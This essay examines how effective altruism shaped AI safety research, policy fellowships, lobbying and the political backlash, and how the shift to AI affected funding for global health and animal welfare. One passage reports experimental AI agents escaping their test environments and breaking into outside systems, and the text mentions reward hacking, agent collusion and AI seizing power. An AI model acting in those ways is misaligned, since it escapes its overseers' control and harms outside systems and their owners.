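A young researcher who depends on these funders is more likely to study how an AI system might escape human control than how an employer's software treats older applicants. People who belong to both effective altruism and AI safety concentrate on loss of control and catastrophic misuse, such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks. They pay less attention to discrimination, working conditions and surveillance, the usual subjects of AI ethics. Effective altruists can defend this focus by arguing that their subjects are more neglected, since many other people already study discrimination. But neglectedness may not be why researchers chose these subjects, because their training, employers and colleagues also influence what they study.

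### Two overlapping literatures

The largest study to map the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both, so safety research has not crowded out ethics research at these conferences.

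They then looked at who wrote papers with whom, and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields, and the published percentages are consistent only if every collaboration involving these people is excluded. Among the rest, safety specialists did 73.5 per cent of their joint work with one another, and the figure for ethics specialists was 68.2 per cent. For each collaboration between the two groups, there were therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, were within one group.

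If the specialists had paired up at random, about 51 per cent of their collaborations would have been with their own side, so the divide is real. But slightly more researchers work on both sides than on only one.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between them. But the figure was still 53 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence has little to do with safety and ethics. Most scientific networks probably depend on a few prolific people in the same way.

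*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, taken from an earlier collection and from a list of laboratories and researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy.

| Subject | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
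|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Almost no work on remedies | The largest subject |
| Loss of control | Reward hacking, self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents | Little, and mostly about agents working with people |
| Work and the environment | Little on present effects, more on society after AGI | Working conditions, management by algorithm, energy use |
| Explaining AI decisions | To prevent failures | To hold someone accountable after a failure |
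| Governance | Technical reliability, misuse of open models | Legal responsibility and accountability |

The most common subject in the safety papers was badly specified systems, which covers poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and unreliable benchmarks. Weapons and political destabilisation appeared less often. Some concerns appeared in both fields, including opaque models, inflated benchmarks and weak international coordination.

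Some of the contrast comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. One of their two ethics conferences has "Fairness" in its name, so a large number of papers on fairness is to be expected. The safety list included Redwood Research and MIRI, which have close ties to effective altruism, but also Google Research, Meta and a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Neither pair of researchers recorded who was an effective altruist. Roytburg and Miller say the movement heavily influences safety research, but they left out preprints, which many safety researchers use instead of conferences. Measuring the effect of membership would require comparing effective altruists with other people who have the same training and similar jobs, which nobody seems to have done.

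Effective altruism's influence on which AI risks get studied is hard to quantify, but the pattern of topics offers some clues. A company that sells AI models has its own reasons to want them reliable, and a computer scientist can study robustness without any opinion about the far future. Interviewing benefit claimants about an automated decision takes different skills, which few safety researchers have. Effective altruism probably explains much more about why people studied AI takeover years before there was any commercial reason to than about why machine learning researchers seldom conduct interviews.

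AI safety and AI ethics may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety papers had become more like that of ethics papers over time, though they note that AI writing tools may be making all researchers' prose more alike.

### The complaint and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers rather than harms that AI companies were already causing.

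Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, collected the grievances that AI ethics and AI safety researchers have with each other. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. They also complain that a group of mostly highly educated, well-off white men has mistaken its own fears for humanity's, and that these men worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. They add that safety has drawn money, students and officials' attention away from people whom algorithms already treat unfairly.

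Some critics trace the whole safety agenda to eugenics, through a family of ideas that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Safety researchers call this unfair, and they have a point, because someone with repellent opinions about human enhancement could still be right that a powerful AI system would be hard to control.

Safety researchers reply that if uncontrollable AI is coming, working only on bias will do nothing to avert disaster. They also resent insults such as "fetish" and comparisons to religion, and the dismissal of language models as "spicy autocorrect", a description that is less convincing now than it once was. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineering objection too, which is that calls for justice or inclusivity can be hard to turn into instructions for the people who build a model.

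Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. If the chance is negligible, money spent on preventing it is wasted, but if it is 5 per cent, the ethics side's priorities look hard to defend unless safety work achieves very little. The two sides also differ in their values, as many safety researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, whereas ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who are already worst off. Yet both sides support many of the same regulations, and neither trusts technology companies to police themselves.

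The charge of distraction is partly a factual claim. In one version, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and the hype draws attention from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed people about extinction. Even if fear did attract investors, it would not follow that this led anyone to neglect present harms such as discrimination. The researchers do accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

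A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both extinction and more immediate risks from AI. Most people can, but if a committee has only one hearing a month, using it to discuss extinction leaves no hearing that month for facial recognition.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

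*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that test part of the claim, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

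Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Their rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance, in the third.

The second study produced one contrary result. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third and largest study.

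Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. They may have been expressing general unease about AI more than comparing particular outcomes.

These experiments are good evidence that readers who worry about extinction don't stop worrying about bias. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends a dollar on one risk cannot spend it on the other. Participants also saw only a few headlines and answered immediately, so the studies cannot show what years of such coverage might do.

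Campaigners who worry about extinction may still have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern than extinction did. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilise the public. If campaigners take their advice, fear of extinction could lead them to draw more attention to jobs.

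### Fellows, think tanks and an executive order

Effective altruist donors have also paid to place people in government and think tanks. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.9 million in January 2022 to train a group of fellows and find them posts in AI or biosecurity policy. It then became the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a similar programme. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

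In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts, some of whom were already involved in negotiations over AI regulation. A hostile Naked Capitalism blog post, *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), quotes the article as reporting that photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September, and that Open Philanthropy had stated on a web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation".

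Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because the fellows were working on policies in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that it had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even if that is true, Horizon could still send Congress a group with unusual views, since people who worry about AI catastrophes are more likely to apply.

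Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is an impressive result for career support, but it doesn't show what advice the fellows gave or whether anyone took it.

The evidence of influence is better at RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for AI work and $10 million for biosecurity work, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's description of Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House.

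In April of that year, Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in a framework that never became law.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 did take effect. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in a letter to Matheny, cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had worked particularly on the section requiring companies to report on the training and safety testing of powerful models. The senator added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before it was issued. RAND's spokesperson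 described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

The letter is fiercely partisan and describes the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, but anyone can check the six matching recommendations because the order and Alstott's testimony are both public. The matches could mean only that RAND and the White House had been reading the same experts, so the drafts are better evidence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its requirements lasted less than fifteen months.

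The order also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses, so it is a poor example of existential risk pushing other subjects aside. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, is a better example, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned dangers linked to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. That same week, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on the public.

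Roytburg and Miller argue that the split in research has spread to policy, and accuse the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* of largely neglecting bias. This seems harsh, since the report has sections on bias, jobs and privacy.

### Money for and against regulation

Organisations concerned about extinction came late to formal lobbying. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and each spent close to $100,000 in three months, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. In the spring of 2026, Meta spent an average of $100,000 on lobbying every day and a half, according to company figures published by Issue One, which campaigns against the power of money in politics.

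| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3m |
| Microsoft | about $3m |
| Anthropic | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $1.2m |

These six companies spent nearly $19 million in three months. Their totals cover all their lobbying, from privacy to taxes, and the companies do not all want the same thing. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta's spending hardly changed over the summer, when it came to $5.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

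Lobbying figures leave out grants to think tanks, which have received much of effective altruist donors' policy money. The $15.5 million RAND received from these donors in 2023 equals about an eighth of the AI lobbying total for 2025. This comparison overstates the donors' influence because RAND spent much of the money on research, but it also understates their spending because RAND was only one of their grantees.

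Companies also responded directly to the safety groups. Another Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM and Meta, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he told Politico that being scared was not enough, and that he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop before legislating.

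Election spending is less lopsided. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation and takes money from executives at OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, has raised $140 million, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, had raised $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving before the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million, but that figure counts Anthropic's money, so it includes giving to both sides.

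An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First Action's candidates had won ten of eleven races. Groups that mostly back likely winners will have records like these even if their money changes no votes.

Access to political leaders sometimes influences policy more than spending does. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the investor David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign an order on AI. RAND's staff had helped to write an earlier order.

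### The backlash

Sacks had already singled out effective altruists as opponents. In November 2025, as Trump's adviser on AI, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Fortune (2025) traced the claim to Weiss-Blatt, who had listed hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and found that much of their money came from a few donors. The donors and their grants are real, but this does not show that they manufactured the public's distrust. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried most about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which these donors have mostly left to others.

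By September 2026, several senior officials had joined the attacks on effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of trying to bully the armed forces, and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the attacks had not eased public concern about AI. In a recent Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, far more people than have ever been involved in effective altruism.

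The accusations have changed a good deal in three years. In 2023 Naked Capitalism argued that investors were spreading panic about AI so that regulation would protect big technology companies from small competitors. Officials now accuse effective altruists of holding those same companies back. These two accounts of effective altruists' secret aims can't both be right, although a licensing law could conceivably have both effects, by slowing every company down and putting those that couldn't afford lawyers out of business.

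Some of the published figures are misleading. A *New York Post* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, cites a Bull Moose Project report that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy calls the article deceptive. Coefficient's known grants for AI safety up to the end of 2025 total roughly $1 billion, so most of the $5.9 billion presumably went to other causes, such as malaria nets. The Bull Moose report also gives a figure of $611 million, which combines donations to political candidates with grants to safety organisations, although the two pay for very different things.

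The most detailed accusation appears in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative *Stanford Review* that presents a series of events in July 2026 as a premeditated campaign. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

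Wang documents some real connections. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode.

Other links are weak. Wang notes that the FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million, but the fund closed in 2022, before Hedley became a director at Longview. He connects Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through a former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and a donation to a political committee that Anthropic's money also reached.

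Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these rankings count donations from a company's employees and political committees. The donations may have created goodwill, but they are not evidence that anyone at Anthropic asked for either bill.

People with ties to effective altruism helped to organise the letter. Wang infers that they had planned the campaign in advance, but past jobs, forum accounts and shared donors cannot establish this, though messages or drafts from before 21 July could. The speed of the two bills suggests that someone had text ready, but congressional staff often keep draft bills for the right moment, and Obernolte was amending an existing bill. Lieu had said two years earlier that he wanted to see a concrete harm before he legislated, and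 OpenAI's agents had just caused one.

### A wider agenda

Some effective altruists also think their AI agenda is too narrow, though for different reasons from their critics. In his 2025 essay on effective altruism in the age of AGI, MacAskill urged the movement to work on more of the problems that advanced AI could create, including AI welfare, AI character and the concentration of power. People who work on AI welfare study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. AI character means the values and dispositions that companies train into their models, including whether a model would help its owner break the law.

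Concentration of power is the risk that a small group might use AI to seize or keep control of a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but obedient AI systems might replace them. A company or government could therefore cause a disaster even if its AI did exactly what it was told.

The proposal follows effective altruism's usual reasoning, because these problems could be large and few people work on them. The Macroscopic foundation already funds work on AI welfare. The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected also include work on AI-assisted coups.

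The two fields could share an interest in concentrated power. Ethics researchers have studied the power of technology companies, employers and police forces for years, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as two points on one scale of lost human agency. The overlap is only partial, because MacAskill worries mainly about power that nobody has yet, while a study of how a warehouse monitors its staff concerns power that managers already have.

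AI welfare may well drive the fields further apart. Researchers who regard AI takeover as hype are unlikely to welcome a campaign for chatbot rights, especially while the people who label training data are badly paid. Effective altruists are also divided, since many doubt that digital minds will hold most of the future's value.

AI character looks more promising as common ground. Safety researchers have spent years studying how to give a model values that it will keep under pressure, and ethics researchers have spent as long asking whose values those should be. A company that trains a model for hundreds of millions of people has to answer both questions.

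## What the turn to AI did to other causes

MacAskill's wider agenda would give effective altruists several new problems, all connected with AI. Members who care most about malaria or caged hens might reasonably ask what would happen to those causes. Some believe that AI has crowded other causes out of the movement, while others think it mostly brought in extra money and people. The answer depends partly on whether one looks at a cause's share of the funding or the amount it receives. If a cause receives $60 million out of $100 million one year and $80 million out of $200 million the next, its share drops from 60 to 40 per cent while its budget grows by a third.

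### How members rate the causes

Poverty was once clearly the leading cause among effective altruists. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact, found that 37 per cent of 2,352 respondents named it the top priority, compared with 9.4 per cent for the runner-up, research on how to choose between causes. The .impact team recruited respondents wherever it could, starting with the movement's Facebook page, and warned that they were probably not representative. By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty.

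Global health lost its lead without losing much support. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that the average rating for poverty declined steadily from 2015 to 2020, while ratings for AI and animal welfare rose. But 62 per cent of respondents in 2019 rated poverty a top or near-top priority, and about 70 per cent did so in 2024. (By then the category was called "global health and poverty", which may have helped.)

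The early surveys also made poverty look more dominant than it was, because they divided the long-term future into several causes. In 2019 respondents rated AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks separately, and poverty was the most popular single cause. When Rethink Priorities had them choose just one broad cause, 41 per cent chose the long-term future, more than chose any other.

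Respondents can call every cause a priority, so one cause's rating can rise without another's falling, and most did rise together until 2020. But by 2024 climate change and mental health had fallen to their lowest average ratings on record, while AI and animal welfare had kept rising. Only 5 per cent of respondents called mental health a top priority, and 38 per cent thought climate change should get few resources or none.

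Competition from AI does not easily explain why climate change and mental health fell in the ratings while animal welfare rose, because all three compete with AI for attention. A change in who answered the survey may be part of the explanation. Highly engaged members rate both AI and animal welfare more highly than other members do, while less engaged members prefer climate change. The 2024 survey drew far fewer people than the previous one, and if most of the missing people were less engaged, the ratings would have moved in this direction even if nobody had changed their mind. Effective altruists also have a reason to leave climate change to others, because climate philanthropy is already many times larger than AI safety philanthropy.

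### Where the money went

*Historical EA funding data* counted $2.6 billion in grants between 2012 and 2022, about 63 per cent of which went to global health. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, put global health's share at about 50 per cent of the $1.2 billion given in 2024. Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports the same share for 2025. The share for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to about 30 per cent in 2025.

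That rise seems to have come entirely from Coefficient Giving. Among all other funders, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20 to about 10 per cent, and the share for global health rose from about 60 to about 70 per cent. The table's figures for Coefficient are the memos' rough percentages multiplied by its total giving, which was about $650 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025.

| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 share | 2024 amount | 2025 share | 2025 amount |
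|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 40% | $260m | 35% | $350m |
| Global catastrophic risks | 20% | $130m | 50% | $500m |
| Animal welfare | 10% | $65m | 10% | $100m |
| Movement-building and other | 30% | $195m | 5% | $50m |

Global health's share fell by five percentage points, while its funding rose by about $90 million. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) counts more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals together, which roughly agrees. The jump in funding for catastrophic risks is partly due to relabeling, because the later memo has no separate category for movement-building. But even if all $130 million of the 2024 movement-building money is counted as catastrophic-risk funding, the category still nearly doubled.

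Global health also held up comparatively well when money was short. One reader of Jacco's figures calculated that grants for global health fell by 9 per cent between 2022, the year FTX collapsed, and 2024, while grants for long-term causes fell by 13 per cent and grants for animal welfare by 23 per cent. Jacco at first suspected that AI was drawing money away from global health in 2025, but better figures showed that GiveWell's funding was holding steady.

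The squeeze may have been worse for the causes most closely related to AI. Jacco found that Open Philanthropy's spending on other long-term risks had stayed about the same while its AI spending grew. A reader found this hard to reconcile with the cuts at organisations working on those risks. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had cut back drastically, and two research centres on catastrophic risk had shrunk.

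Funding for global health is growing very fast in 2026. GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million to programmes, so a lack of donors probably did not hold it back. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its grants are likely to approach or exceed $1 billion this year. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations now total $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Of this, $1 billion is for 2026, about what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety that year. Coefficient is also giving significantly more to farm animal welfare.

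Money from AI investments may even end up funding malaria nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a pledge that would fund the nets if those investments succeed.

We can't tell from these figures what donors would have done if nobody had worried about AI. At $5,500 a life, the $500 million that Coefficient spent on catastrophic risks in 2025 would have saved about 90,000 people through malaria nets, if GiveWell could have found enough places to use them at that price. Some of the money would probably have gone to global health, and some would have gone unspent. Either way, effective altruists supply too small a part of the world's health aid for a change in their priorities to do as much damage as the US government did when it froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025. After the freeze, GiveWell's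 researchers forecast a 35 per cent fall in global health funding, as Moore and Hoeijmakers report.

In the winter of 2023 to 2024, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists how they would divide the movement's resources. A few months earlier, 38 people who help run the movement's shared organisations had answered a similar question before the Meta Coordination Forum, a private planning meeting.

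| | Helping people in the near term | AI and other existential risks | Animals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members would give | 30% | 39% | 24% | 7% |
| Organisers would give | 14% | 65% | 12% | 9% |
| Money given in 2025 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Global health received a larger share of the money than either group would have chosen. The comparison is loose, because "resources" includes people's time as well as money, and many of GiveWell's donors may have no interest in effective altruism. Someone could also sensibly want money to go to malaria nets, which are easy to buy in bulk, and talented graduates to work on AI safety. Animal welfare fared worst against members' wishes, receiving less than half the share they wanted, though this was up from the roughly 5 per cent it was on course to receive in 2022.

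### Conferences and local groups

A conference has a fixed number of rooms and hours, so a talk on AI replaces a talk on something else. Before an effective altruism conference in Boston, the organisers estimated that about 10 per cent of attendees would focus on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15 per cent of the programme. A newcomer interested only in global health, who had asked them while applying, found this encouraging but would have doubted whether to go if half as many attendees had shared that focus. Another reader of the discussion had heard global health workers at these conferences wonder whether they still belonged.

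Career advice has shifted further toward AI, since 80,000 Hours now concentrates on it. Funding for building the movement already favored longtermist work before that. Between 2021 and 2023, funders spent about $106 million on finding and training people for longtermist work, while the largest item for global health was $51 million for research on priorities.

The essayist who likened the shift from effective altruism to AI safety to a tidal wave describes a retreat held by a local group that had dropped the movement's name. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where the essayist would once have expected 70 per cent, and a talk on earning money to give away left people politely puzzled. The essayist admits to fictionalising the scene, so it illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it.

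Some people who cannot find their own cause at the movement's events will go elsewhere, and global health workers have many other options. In a survey from the winter of 2023 to 2024, almost a third of respondents said they would probably not have joined the movement if the causes they cared about most at the time had received little interest from effective altruists. A majority thought they probably would have joined anyway because of the movement's ideas.

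### How much discontent there is

Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a survey of 398 people in December 2023 and early January 2024. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. All respondents could give reasons for dissatisfaction, and 304 did. Of these, 22 per cent said the way the community prioritizes causes was a very important reason, and 16 per cent named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

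The two groups overlap heavily, so adding them would count many people twice. Leadership, scandals, and concerns about diversity and inclusion each drew 18 to 20 per cent, so no single complaint dominated. Still, the focus on AI and the long term bothered slightly more people than the FTX scandal did, at 13 per cent, only a year after FTX collapsed.

The 22 per cent comes to about 67 people, or 17 per cent of everyone who took the survey. The true level of discontent could be higher, since people who had already left in frustration were unlikely to answer, or lower, since annoyed members may have been keener to respond. *EA Survey 2022* found that members who favoured longtermist causes over near-term ones were more satisfied with the community. The others may have felt neglected, but longtermists might also be happier with the movement for other reasons, such as having more friends in it.

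### The case for separating

Tom Barnes argued in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023) that the two communities should grow separately. AI safety would recruit among AI researchers, and effective altruism would grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. A malaria researcher can have a full career without meeting an effective altruist, and Barnes would like the same to be true of someone in AI safety. He called his post rough speculation and illustrated it with overlapping circles. One reader asked what the circles were based on apart from intuition.

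AI safety needs people who will never be effective altruists. If avoiding a catastrophe requires civil servants, security engineers and computer science professors, it makes little sense to start by asking them to read about population ethics. Another reader pointed out that many AI safety researchers within effective altruism don't accept its wider philosophy.

Reputation is another reason for separating. In the December 2023 survey, 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. Senior American officials now use the movement's name as an insult, so an AI safety group that wants to meet them has more reason to keep its distance than it did then. The association also has a downside for effective altruism, because a newcomer who finds the EA Forum full of posts about AI may conclude that the movement's members have lost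 interest in the poor. One person who finished an AI safety fellowship had not realised that effective altruism conferences covered AI until someone suggested going to one.

People may also deceive themselves about which cause matters most. If most of the jobs are in AI, a member who can't find work in global health has an incentive to conclude that AI is the most important problem.

### The case for staying together

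Some of Barnes's readers wanted more overlap. One argued that AI safety researchers think too much about human interests, and that people who have worked on animal welfare could correct this. The reader also thought global health workers could help test the claim, popular with opponents of AI safety, that poor countries need advanced AI as soon as possible.

Effective altruism has also been compared to a university, which remains useful after its students graduate. On this view, AI safety will eventually leave the movement and new causes will join. But global health and animal welfare existed long before effective altruism, with their own journals, charities and debates. AI safety developed largely within the movement, so it would have more to replace if it left.

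The essayist fears that the ethics will be lost. An organisation that avoids moral language to win influence may forget what it wanted the influence for, just as an idealistic politician can keep compromising until only the career is left. The essayist complains that a summary reading for BlueDot's introductory AI course covered discrimination, copyright and car accidents before reaching what the essayist considers the real risks, and several times met people who had finished the course but did not seem to know that anyone worried about extinction.

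A researcher in AI ethics would probably regard that reading list as an improvement. The essayist's complaint will persuade only people who already rank extinction far above the other harms, but to them it is serious. A reader of the essay described how the drift might happen. An organisation hires experts from outside the movement, and they change its outlook a little. The employees most worried about extinction dislike the change and leave, so the next hires change it more. After a few rounds, the organisation has the influence it wanted but no longer wants to use it against existential risk.

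This is plausible, but neither the essayist nor the reader offers a documented case. A fair test would compare what organisations worked on before and after they dropped the movement's name. The essayist concedes that many of these compromises are sensible and that the situation is not yet a crisis.

### What the experts wanted in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent questions to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. They asked what share of the movement's resources should go to AI safety over the next year or two, assuming it was then getting 30 per cent. Answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 100 per cent. One expert suggested perhaps 25 per cent because they were unimpressed with how the field was using its latest money. Another could imagine anything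 from somewhat less than the current share to everything.

A majority agreed that most organisations with effective altruism in their branding should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. A majority also thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improves people's work on AI safety, because it encourages them to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Some added that it can steer promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive questions. It is consistent to value the movement's influence while avoiding its name, but this puts the movement in an awkward position.

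Justen and colleagues warned that their employer was less likely to know experts who think effective altruism makes work on AI worse, and 35 per cent of those surveyed responded. The answers therefore mainly show that even experts on good terms with the movement disagreed widely about how far it should turn to AI.

The organisers who answered the Meta Coordination Forum's survey that summer wanted a one-sided separation. On a seven-point scale of agreement, they averaged 5.4 for leaving effective altruist ideas out of most AI safety outreach and 5.6 for including AI safety in most effective altruist outreach. This would protect AI safety from effective altruism's reputation, but it wouldn't help the global health worker deciding whether to go to Boston.

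By February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was asking a narrower question, about where people already working on existential risk should put more or less effort. It surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The Centre did not ask them how much effective altruists should spend on AI compared with poverty or animals, or what they thought of the brand, so the two surveys are only partly comparable.

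Attendees scored each area from −2, for much less effort, to +2, for much more. The risk of people using AI to seize power, which MacAskill also emphasises, came first with an average of 0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. AI systems seizing power for themselves, the field's original worry, scored −0.14. Nearly all of that negative score came from attendees who expected human-level AI after 2032. Only 15 per cent put technical safety research among the three sub-fields most in need of significantly more resources, well behind policy and advocacy.

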